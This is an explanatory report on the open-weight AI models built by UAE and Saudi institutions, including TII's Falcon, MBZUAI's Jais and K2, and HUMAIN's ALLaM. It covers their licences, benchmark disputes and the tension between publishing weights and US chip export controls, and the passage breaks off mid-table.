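# The Gulf states' open AI models and their stake in rules on releasing weights

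## Who builds AI models in the Gulf, and what open release and export control mean

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia both spend state money on developing large AI models, and both publish models that anyone can download. The chips come largely from American companies, above all Nvidia, and US export law gives the American government a say over who receives them. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the Gulf states' national AI plans as so closely tied to Nvidia's chips that a sharp change in the company's strategy would hurt them. To get the chips, the Gulf states must also persuade officials in Washington that sensitive technology will stay under control. They may not be able to keep doing this while publishing models, because publishing a model means giving up control of it.

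### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes. The final strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

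AI models are trained in stages. The first and most expensive stage uses an immense collection of text and other material to produce a base model. Others can train that model further for their own purposes, such as conversation in Arabic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The later stages need less computing power but a good deal of human labour. A developer that starts from somebody else's base model therefore avoids most of the computing cost, which is one reason published weights matter to countries that started developing AI late.

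Developers can share a model to different degrees:

- A closed model is one that people can use only through its owner's service. They send it requests and get answers back, but never hold the weights. HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, offers its Arabic model ALLaM 34B through a chat application and runs it on machines inside the kingdom.
- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under whatever licence. The licence may still forbid certain uses or demand payment for them.
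- A fully open model is an open-weight model that comes with its training data (or the recipe for assembling the data), its training code and its logs, so that outsiders can check how the developer made it and try to make it again. The K2 models from Abu Dhabi are the Gulf's main example.

Companies and newspapers often call any open-weight model "open source", which can mislead. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) used the term for a new model in Abu Dhabi's Falcon series, which the institute released under its own licence. Open-source software normally comes with very few conditions, and experts still disagree about which parts of an AI model a developer must publish to call it open source.

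A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can modify copies, host them independently and pass them on, out of the developer's sight. The owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, or repair a fault for everyone at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this, and although it can issue a corrected version, nobody has to install it. Built-in safeguards do not hold well either, since a user with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A licence that bans military use gives the publisher grounds to sue an army that uses the model, but no practical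 way to stop it.

There are still good reasons to publish model weights. Universities and small companies can study models they could not afford to train, adapt them to neglected languages, and run them on their own computers without sending private data abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists spreading power and helping safety research among the benefits, and warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. It also warns that publishing other models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards.

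The risk a release adds, which specialists call its marginal risk, depends partly on what people can already download. For a Gulf model, the relevant comparison is with the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates trail the best closed models by less than a year. A Gulf model weaker than these adds little risk. This argument has a known flaw, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one if every developer reasons this way.

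### Training compute and mixture-of-experts models

Anyone who wants to restrict the release of powerful models has to say which models count as powerful. One common yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of them weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

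Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which complicates the calculation. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for each token are called active parameters, and only these enter the formula. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a third of the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model has almost six times as many parameters. A rule that set its limit by training compute could therefore apply to the smaller model but not the larger one.

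A second difficulty is that the compute used in the first stage of training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Since early 2025, developers have increasingly improved their models through later stages of training and extra computation when the models are used.

### The Emirati institutions

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi, whose ruler is also the federal president, runs most of the country's AI effort. Its government set up the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) to choose the emirate's technology priorities and fund research on them. The council uses the phrase "capability is sovereignty" to describe itself for the STS forum, an international science meeting. The phrase is a fair summary of sovereign AI, the term for a state's effort to have models or computing capacity under its own control.

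The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is the council's applied research arm, so Falcon is the product of a government laboratory. The council's secretary-general, Faisal al Bannai, is also an adviser to the president. AI is only part of TII's work. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists ten research centres, including cryptography, directed energy, and propulsion and space.

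A second source of models is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. Its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) builds K2.

G42 is harder to classify because it works in data centres, cloud computing and AI applications, and has also helped develop open models, notably the Arabic series Jais. According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, it began in 2018 under the Royal Group, the business of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, took a stake in 2020. The American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft also invested in 2024.

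G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the president's brother and the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) also identified him as the UAE's national security adviser. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* calls Microsoft a minority shareholder and lists its president, Brad Smith, as a director, along with the head of Mubadala. G42's cloud company, Core42, rents out computing power.

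MGX, the last of the Abu Dhabi bodies, invests in AI but does not build models. A state council on AI announced it in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs its board. MGX holds stakes in competing AI developers and in data centres. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts its gain on the American company Anthropic alone at $20 billion. Abu Dhabi's research bodies publish weights, while the emirate also profits, through MGX, from a company that keeps its weights private.

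### The Saudi institutions

Saudi Arabia's effort began at the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency that developed the first ALLaM models, and is now centred on the company HUMAIN. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025 and chairs it. He is also prime minister and chairman of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that founded the company.

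The launch of HUMAIN was intended partly for an American audience. OMalia (2025) forwarded the announcement in an email, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, and presented it as preparation for President Trump's visit to the kingdom that week. The email is now in the US Justice Department's register of foreign agents.

PIF, which used to own the whole company, now holds 51%. On 1 November 2026, Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that the oil company Saudi Aramco had completed its purchase of the other 49%, with about $2.6 billion in cash to follow during 2026. Since the Saudi state also owns most of Aramco, the sale has barely reduced state control of HUMAIN. A public share offering might reduce it slightly. HUMAIN has been preparing for one, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no fixed date or size for it.

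In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and HUMAIN. HUMAIN's remit covers data centres, cloud services, models and applications, so in Saudi Arabia the company that must meet American conditions on the chips also decides whether to publish weights. In the UAE, the makers of Falcon and K2 are separate from G42, and a promise by G42 does not automatically bind them.

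Qatar, the other Gulf state with a notable programme, has a family of Arabic models called Fanar, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

### How an American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on AI chips. A company that wants to ship these chips abroad has to work through a series of questions.

1. What is the item? BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. The most capable AI chips, and servers that contain them, fall under codes such as 3A090 and 4A090, and the rules call them advanced computing items.
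2. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into groups, some of which get easier treatment than others. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that the top tier of AI chips needs a licence for any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5.
3. Who will receive and use it? The same chip may go freely to one company and need permission for another in the same city.
4. Does the shipment need an export licence, meaning BIS's permission to send the item to a given recipient? If so, the exporter applies, and officials judge the application under a published review policy. That policy can change at short notice: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) altered it for certain semiconductors in January 2026.
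5. On what conditions? Approval can oblige the recipient to guard the chips against theft, to screen its own customers, or to keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres.

The UAE shows how the second and third questions interact. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to the favoured group A:5. The move did not itself lift the licence requirement for AI chips, which stayed in place for every Emirati recipient except those on a new list of approved entities. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that the approval for UAE government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations.

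American control continues after the chips arrive. The law also covers re-export, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh generally cannot send them on to a third country that would itself need a licence. Because a data centre project takes deliveries over several years, a recipient that breaks its promises risks losing the next shipment, which gives the conditions much of their force.

The main worry is diversion, which means that goods end up with someone other than the approved recipient, in this case China. A dealer might smuggle chips there or, more simply, a Gulf data centre could rent its machines to a Chinese company over the internet without moving any chips. G42 came under suspicion early because American officials thought it was too close to the Chinese government. It said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained in December 2023, "We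 cannot work with both sides." BIS still takes such commitments into account. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's promises to protect sensitive American technology among the reasons BIS gave for the July rule.

### Where the two policies meet

Gulf officials present open models as a source of standing and independence. Al Bannai said the Falcon release in January 2026 would support "long-term technological resilience". Open models do provide some independence, because a foreign company can't switch off a model that a ministry runs from its own copy of the weights. But the ministry still needs chips to run the model, and more chips to train the next one.

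Open release could conflict with export control because inspectors can count the chips in a building but not the copies of a file. Once a Gulf model's weights are published, a Chinese laboratory can download them as easily as anyone else can. If American officials came to regard a model trained on American chips as sensitive technology in its own right, they would see publishing its weights as another form of diversion.

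However, the present controls developed around hardware and access to it, and some powerful American interests want more open models. Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which G42 joined in July 2026. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng as saying at the time that "Frontier open models are essential." Nine days earlier, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported Core42's argument that the new export status would make AI more secure. The same corporate group argued for both open weights and tight custody of chips in a single month, and apparently saw no contradiction. Whether the two positions are consistent depends on whether and how the chip conditions apply to models, and on how capable a Gulf model would have to be before a rule on weights applied to it.

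## Falcon: how Abu Dhabi's research institute builds and licenses its models

In 2023 TII trained one of the largest open-weight models then available. Its newer Falcon models are much smaller, and much of its recent work has focused on Arabic. TII has changed its licence several times, and the current version lets TII revise its acceptable-use rules after people have downloaded the weights.

| Date | Model | Parameters | What set it apart |
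|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion (also a 7 billion version) | Training text mostly from cleaned web pages |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | Same approach at a much larger scale |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B | 11 billion | One version also handles images |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B | 7 billion | An alternative to the standard design |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1 to 10 billion | Small general-purpose models |
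| May 2025 | Falcon Arabic | 7 billion | Falcon 3 with further training in Arabic |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 0.5 to 34 billion | Two designs combined in every layer |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R 7B | 7.6 billion | Step-by-step reasoning |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1 Arabic | 3, 7 and 34 billion | Long documents and dialects |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | The Emirati dialect |

### Training on cleaned web pages

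The first Falcon models were transformers, the standard design for language models. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) explain that the team at TII preferred proven methods and put its effort into scale and data. The team trained Falcon 40B on one trillion tokens with 384 Nvidia A100 chips, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096. TII rented the chips through Amazon's cloud, so it didn't have to buy its own.

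Many developers believed that a good model needed curated text, such as books and scientific papers, as well as web pages. Trillions of tokens of curated text were hard to collect because each source needed separate preparation, and some owners had begun to forbid the use of their text for AI training. The team therefore tested whether thoroughly cleaned web pages alone would be enough.

The result was RefinedWeb, a collection of about five trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The cleaning had three main steps:

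1. Extract the text from each page, keep the pages in English, and drop known adult sites.
2. Use simple rules to remove low-quality text.
3. Remove duplicates, in two stages. Repeated passages can harm a model, and larger models are more likely to memorise them.

To find out how much this helped, the researchers trained small models of identical design on different collections and compared their average accuracy on a set of language tasks. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 59.8%, against 57.9% for one trained on The Pile, a popular curated collection. A model trained on text that had been through only the first step scored 57.4%. Filtering raised this to 58.2%, and removing duplicates accounted for most of the remaining gain. C4, an older web collection, did about as well as RefinedWeb, at 59.6%, but was too small to train a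 model like Falcon 180B.

Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged that the test models were small and that the tasks did not include programming, where The Pile would probably have done better. Replacing part of the web text with books, technical writing or conversations did not help significantly, and too many books or technical papers made the model worse. The final training text was 84% web pages, and the rest was books, conversations, code and technical writing. When the team tested adding other languages to the English text, it considered only those in the Latin alphabet, which left out Arabic.

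Falcon 40B reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from that time, put it narrowly ahead of Meta's LLaMA on the four benchmarks that Hugging Face tracked. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement reported that Falcon 180B later reached the top as well. Based on TII's own evaluations, Almazrouei and colleagues counted Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. These rankings are more than three years old, and today's Falcon models are far from the frontier.

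### Why the models became smaller

Falcon 180B was free to download, but it was expensive to use because it typically needed eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 7-billion-parameter version could run on a good laptop, and the models that followed Falcon 180B were much closer to that size. Even the largest Falcon-H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, has less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B.

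TII's leaders presented this as a choice. When Falcon-H1 launched, Aletihad quoted Faisal al Bannai, who heads TII's parent council, as saying that "AI leadership is not about scale for the sake of scale". Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said the team had built the model for places where resources are limited. In Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM*, Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief AI researcher, argued that very small models can run directly on people's devices, which protects privacy and shortens delays.

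These are good reasons, but they also suit TII's interests. A developer that cannot match the spending of the largest American and Chinese companies can still lead among small models. Small models also need fewer imported chips to train and run, although TII's officials have mainly cited access and usefulness.

### Two designs in one layer

Falcon-H1 also departed from an earlier design decision. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues had decided against state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, because they had seen little proof that these worked at scale. Falcon Mamba later used a state-space design alone, and Falcon-H1 combined a state-space design with a transformer.

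A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. This helps the model pick out an exact detail, such as a name many pages back, but the computer has to keep a record of every earlier token, which grows with the text. For Falcon 180B, Almazrouei and colleagues put this record at about 10 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. They could cut it to 335 megabytes by making parts of the attention mechanism share entries. Even then, a text of 256,000 tokens would need more than 40 gigabytes.

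A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each new token. Memory use stays the same however long the text is, and computation grows only in proportion to the length. But a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail.

Each layer of Falcon-H1 has an attention branch and a state-space branch, which process the same text in parallel before the layer combines their results. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) compares Falcon-H1 with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The Qwen model instead puts different types of attention in separate layers, with six full attention layers placed among 18 that use a form of attention that needs less computation.

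The combined design helps most when a model produces long outputs, as Falcon-H1R 7B routinely does because it is a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), TII's researchers compared the model's speed on Nvidia H100 chips with that of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer of similar size. With answers of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and many requests at once, Falcon-H1R produced 20% to 100% more text per second.

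TII also reported high accuracy for the model's size. According to Aletihad, it scored 88.1% on AIME-24, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, while a ServiceNow model with twice as many parameters scored 86.2%. On a group of programming tests it scored 34%, against 33.4% for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-32B, a gap too small to mean much. In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*, Hacid partly credited the model's efficiency to a method that discards lines of reasoning in which the model has low confidence. The test results came from TII, and the rival models all date from 2025 or earlier.

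### Arabic models and the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard

TII's first Arabic Falcon came two years after Falcon 40B. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, by Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, describes how the team adapted the existing Falcon 3 model instead of training one from scratch. A model trained mostly on English tends to split Arabic words into many fragments, which makes Arabic text slow to process. TII added 32,000 Arabic tokens to Falcon 3's vocabulary and gave each one starting values taken from existing tokens with related meanings. The team then continued training on text written by Arabic speakers, avoiding machine translations, which can bring in foreign cultural assumptions.

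Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), the researchers' own account, reports that they trained on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and a mixture of other languages, to preserve the abilities Falcon-H1 already had. This suggests that they started from Falcon-H1's weights, although TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* describes the model as designed "from the ground up" around Arabic. The researchers also increased the share of text in dialects, since Arabic speakers use formal Arabic mainly in writing and official settings. The 7B and 34B versions accept up to 256,000 tokens at a time, eight times as many as Falcon Arabic.

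The main public comparison of such models is the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, hosted on Hugging Face, which ranks them on a collection of Arabic tests. TII reported about 62% for the 3B version, 71.7% for the 7B and about 75% for the 34B. The 7B beat Qatar's Fanar-9B and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM-7B, and the 34B beat Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The 34B has almost five times as many parameters as the 7B but scored only about three points higher, and it did no better on AraDice, a test of dialects. This supports Hacid's argument, reported in TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, that better data and wider coverage of dialects can make up for a lack of scale.

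TII ran these tests itself, using different software from the leaderboard's, and said this usually changed a score by less than a point. It tested a newer version of ALLaM than the leaderboard had, which raised the rival model's score. Hacid and Ahmed Alzubaidi, who both worked on Falcon-H1 Arabic, also co-authored the leaderboard's second version. That is still a conflict of interest, but anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the tests. The figures for the earlier Falcon Arabic were harder to assess because, as Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* noted, TII had supplied all of them and the model was not yet on the leaderboard.

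In Stanford University's *HELM Arabic* ranking (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), open-weight models made specifically for Arabic did worse than large multilingual ones. The best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with an average score of 0.786 out of 1. But the newest Arabic-specific model tested dated from October 2024, before TII had released any Arabic Falcon, so the finding may not hold for TII's models. The ranking also has a conflict of interest, because the researchers produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first.

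### Falcon-Emirati and the Alyah test

In October 2026 TII narrowed its focus from Arabic in general to the Emirati dialect with Falcon-Emirati. It built the model on Falcon-H1 Arabic, using Emirati material, formal Arabic texts about Emirati culture, and synthetic text generated from specially designed language resources. TII had trained Falcon Arabic only on native writing. It probably added synthetic text for Falcon-Emirati because people speak Emirati far more than they write it, so there is little text to collect.

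Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect, and beat every open model in the comparison. TII also wrote this test. According to TII's *Alyah*, the test covers greetings, proverbs, oral poetry and other expressions that make little sense when translated literally.

Alyah uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures how well a model recognises good Emirati, not how well it writes it. Another test shows that the difference can be large. Gulf News' *UAE researchers develop first benchmark for AI across 13 Arab dialects* reported that researchers at MBZUAI, the university that builds K2, recruited 26 native speakers from 13 countries to write conversations for it. The strongest models chose the culturally appropriate reply about 95% of the time. Middle East AI News'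 *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reported that they succeeded only about half the time when they had to produce dialect, and that Emirati was among the hardest dialects. Falcon-Emirati may do better because TII built it for this purpose, but its Alyah score cannot show that.

Al Bannai told Al Bayan that having such abilities inside the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. The announcement offered Falcon-Emirati through TII's own service, Falcon Chat, and did not mention a download or a licence.

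### What the licences allow

TII first released Falcon 40B under terms that required anyone whose commercial application of the model earned more than $1 million to pay TII a 10% "authorization fee". Within days TII dropped the fee and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. In *UAE’s Falcon 40B, World’s Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute*, TII attributed the change to worldwide demand for inclusive access to AI. Apache 2.0 gives people rights that TII cannot withdraw to use, change and sell the model for any lawful purpose, as long as they pass on the licence and notices and mark the files they have changed.

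For Falcon 180B, TII wrote a licence of its own. TII (2024) publishes the full text on the Falcon website, along with those of the later licences. It kept much of Apache's wording and added several restrictions:

- Section 9 forbids "Hosting Use" without TII's written permission. This means offering the model to outsiders as a shared or managed service, through an interface (API) that lets their software send it requests or train it further. A company may still build the model into a finished product where it works in the background.
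- Section 5 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy on TII's website. TII may update the policy "from time to time", and users are responsible for checking the site and following the latest version.
- Section 4 requires anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version of it, to include the use restrictions in their own agreements with recipients. It also requires them to pass on the hosting limits "as set out in Section 8", but Section 8 is about trademarks. This looks like a drafting mistake.
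- Section 6 requires public statements about a modified version to name TII as the source of the technology.

TII left the ban on hosting out of the licence for Falcon 2 11B in May 2024 and out of the general Falcon licence of December 2024, which covers any model TII attaches it to. Both licences kept the use policy, the duty to pass that policy on and the requirement to credit TII. Use is now free of charge for everyone, including hosts.

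A start-up might sell shops a customer-service app built on Falcon. A cloud company might host Falcon and charge other businesses for API access. A ministry in another country might run Falcon on its own servers to summarise documents for its staff.

| User | Falcon 40B, first terms | Falcon 40B, Apache 2.0 | Falcon 180B licence | General Falcon licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Pays the 10% fee once its app earns over $1 million | Free for any lawful purpose | Free, within the use policy | Free, within the use policy |
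| Cloud company | Pays the same fee above $1 million | Free for any lawful purpose | Needs TII's permission and a separate licence | Free, within the use policy |
| Foreign ministry | No fee, as it earns nothing from the model | Free for any lawful purpose | Free, within the use policy | Free, within the use policy |

The start-up could lose its free use of Falcon 180B if it let the shops' own software send requests directly to the model, because that would count as hosting and require permission. The cloud company is better off under the general licence, but in practice it has to hold its customers to the use policy, because it is running the model when a customer breaks the rules.

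The ministry pays nothing under any of the licences, though it may have the most to consider. Nobody abroad can switch off its copy of a recent Falcon model, but by using the model it agrees to rules that another state's research body can rewrite. Only the old Apache-licensed versions of Falcon 40B and Falcon 7B come without this condition.

### Whether TII can enforce its use policy

TII can act only against users it can identify. It can easily find a company that sells a Falcon service publicly, and such a company has a reputation and customers to lose, but TII would struggle to find someone who runs a private copy.

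Even when TII knows who has broken its use policy, the licence gives it weaker means of enforcement than it could have. The licence grants copyright permission "subject to" its terms, so TII could argue that a user who breaks the policy no longer has permission. But it also describes that permission as irrevocable. It ends a user's patent rights if that user sues over patents, but has no similar clause for breaking the use policy. It also doesn't specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute. By contrast, the terms of TII's Falcon mobile app, in force since November 2025, specify UAE law and courts and let TII suspend a user without notice.

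Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If copyright doesn't apply, TII would have to treat the licence as a contract, and someone who received the file from a friend may never have agreed to it. A court might also refuse to hold users to a policy update that TII published after they had downloaded the model.

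In practice the policy probably influences only law-abiding companies, which tend to read licences and avoid trouble.

### How open Falcon is

TII describes its models as open source. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue with Dutch public research funding, checks such descriptions against what developers publish. Its entry *Falcon* examined Falcon-H1 34B in September 2025. The reviewers credited TII with publishing the weights, a detailed technical paper and thorough documentation of the model. They found no training code and only a small sample of the data for the base model. They concluded that the Falcon licence is "not an open license". The index looks for licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which cannot restrict what people use the software for.

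Almazrouei and colleagues put the sample of RefinedWeb that TII published in 2023 at 600 billion tokens. This is only about an eighth of the whole collection, but still a great deal of text. The sample belongs to the first generation of Falcon models, so it provides little information about the data used to train Falcon-H1.

TII's own licence supports the index on the main point. It defines the "source" form of a model to include the training data and the "object" form as the trained model itself, and states that TII releases its models in object form only.

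TII defends its terms as a balance. At the launch of Falcon-H1, it described the licence as permissive and said it promotes ethical use, and Hacid has described open release as a commitment to access and collaboration. This defence has some merit, because the licence is free, allows commercial use and modification, and puts few burdens on an honest user. TII also gave up a possible source of income when it dropped the royalty and later the limits on hosting.

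Many kinds of research need only a model's weights. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), outside researchers disabled the attention and state-space branches of the smallest Falcon-H1 model, one at a time in each of its 36 layers, to see what each contributed. They needed only one graphics chip and no help from TII. Reproducing the model's training would have required data and code that TII did not release.

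## Jais and K2: the UAE's other open models and its turn to full openness

In September 2026 the university MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Falcon 180B, the largest model TII has released. MBZUAI also publishes the training code and most of the training data, which TII keeps private, and its licence has no use policy. The university's earlier models include the Arabic series Jais and a reasoning model. Outside researchers disputed the reasoning model's test scores.

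### Jais

Jais began in 2023 as a joint project of MBZUAI, the G42 subsidiary Inception, and the American AI chipmaker Cerebras. Its developers had far less Arabic text than English. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on the newest version, the first models had up to 30 billion parameters and were trained on a mix of Arabic, English and computer code. Most of the Arabic was the formal written language. Jais 2, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, put more weight on dialects and on subjects such as poetry, cooking and Islam.

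The developers trained both of these from scratch. For Jais 3, in November 2026, they took the six finished K2 Horizon models and continued training them in Arabic. Natural Arabic from websites and literature made up only about 19% of the text for this stage, while translated and synthetic Arabic made up about 38%. The team also repeated some of K2 Horizon's training material so that the models would keep their earlier abilities.

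On the team's tests, average Arabic scores rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model. The team had removed 5.3% of the questions from its Arabic test sets after three AI models all flagged them as flawed. One question gave 15 as the number of NATO members, when there are now 32. Developers who edit the tests for their own models could tilt the results, but the team published the discarded questions so that others can check them.

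### The first K2 Think and the dispute over its scores

K2 is MBZUAI's general-purpose model series and is unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) builds the series. The institute launched in May 2025 with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley (MBZUAI, 2025).

In September 2025 the institute and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2025) said the model outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger, and Cheng, Fan and colleagues claimed "frontier performance" for it in *K2-Think*. Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025) reported that it was built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba had therefore already paid for the most expensive stage of training, and the institute added the later reasoning training.

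Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the results in a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They made four main objections:

- The training data overlapped with the tests. About half of the problems that the institute used from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, also appeared in K2 Think's training data, so the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out.
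- K2 Think had help. A second model planned its approach, and the system chose the best of three answers, while the rival models answered once and alone.
- The institute ran some rivals at weaker settings. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, although a high setting was available.
- The overall mathematics score gave every problem equal weight. Omni-MATH supplied about two-thirds of the problems, so the test with the overlap dominated the result.

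When the ETH researchers tested K2 Think themselves on recent mathematics competitions, it did worse than the smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

The second objection is partly about presentation. Cheng and colleagues called K2 Think a "reasoning system", and a developer may reasonably build a planner and extra attempts into a product. But it then makes little sense to compare the system's size with that of a single model answering once. The overlap is more serious, because a score on problems the model has already seen is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. The ETH researchers could find the overlap only because the training data was public.

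MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), which describes the next version, partly answers the criticism. The team reported removing material that matched the main tests from its training data, and it cited results from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. The paper does not mention the ETH post or correct the earlier scores.

### K2-V2 and the claim to be "fully sovereign"

The institute replaced Qwen with a base model of its own. *K2-V2* (2025), published that December, describes training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. The K2 team argued that openness is not enough, because a weak model is of little use to researchers or companies. It reported that K2-V2 outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a slightly larger model from the same generation as K2 Think's base, and came close to the much larger Qwen3-235B.

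K2 Think V2 followed in January 2026. The team trained K2-V2 further with only about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to MBZUAI, this raised the model's overall Artificial Analysis score by four points. The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, fell from 89% to 52%. The score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. The team had not yet trained the model to use tools.

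In a joint announcement with G42 and Cerebras, MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", meaning that the institute had trained the base model itself, selected all the training data and published every stage of the work. The first K2 Think did not qualify because Alibaba had developed its base model and had not published that model's training data.

The phrase is fair as a description of who trained the model, but the institute still relied on foreign suppliers:

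- **Chips.** *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the next generation, describes servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, the same configuration that the institute had used for K2-V2.
- **Data.** The team used a model from the French company Mistral to write question-and-answer text for K2-V2, about 950 billion words of it. Some of the science questions for K2 Think V2 came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset.
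- **Services.** Cerebras and Amazon's cloud company AWS are both American, and both offer K2 Horizon to customers. The institute also stores copies of its checkpoints with Amazon.

None of these suppliers can take K2 Think V2 away from the UAE, just as Alibaba could not have taken back Qwen 2.5. But the institute now knows what its base model was trained on and can train a successor without waiting for Alibaba, though it still needs to buy or rent American chips to do so. The switch from Qwen also removed a Chinese dependency while Abu Dhabi was trying to reassure Washington, although MBZUAI's announcements do not give this as a reason.

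### K2 Horizon and its results

On 3 September 2026 the institute released six K2 Horizon models under Apache 2.0.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens in the first training stage | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
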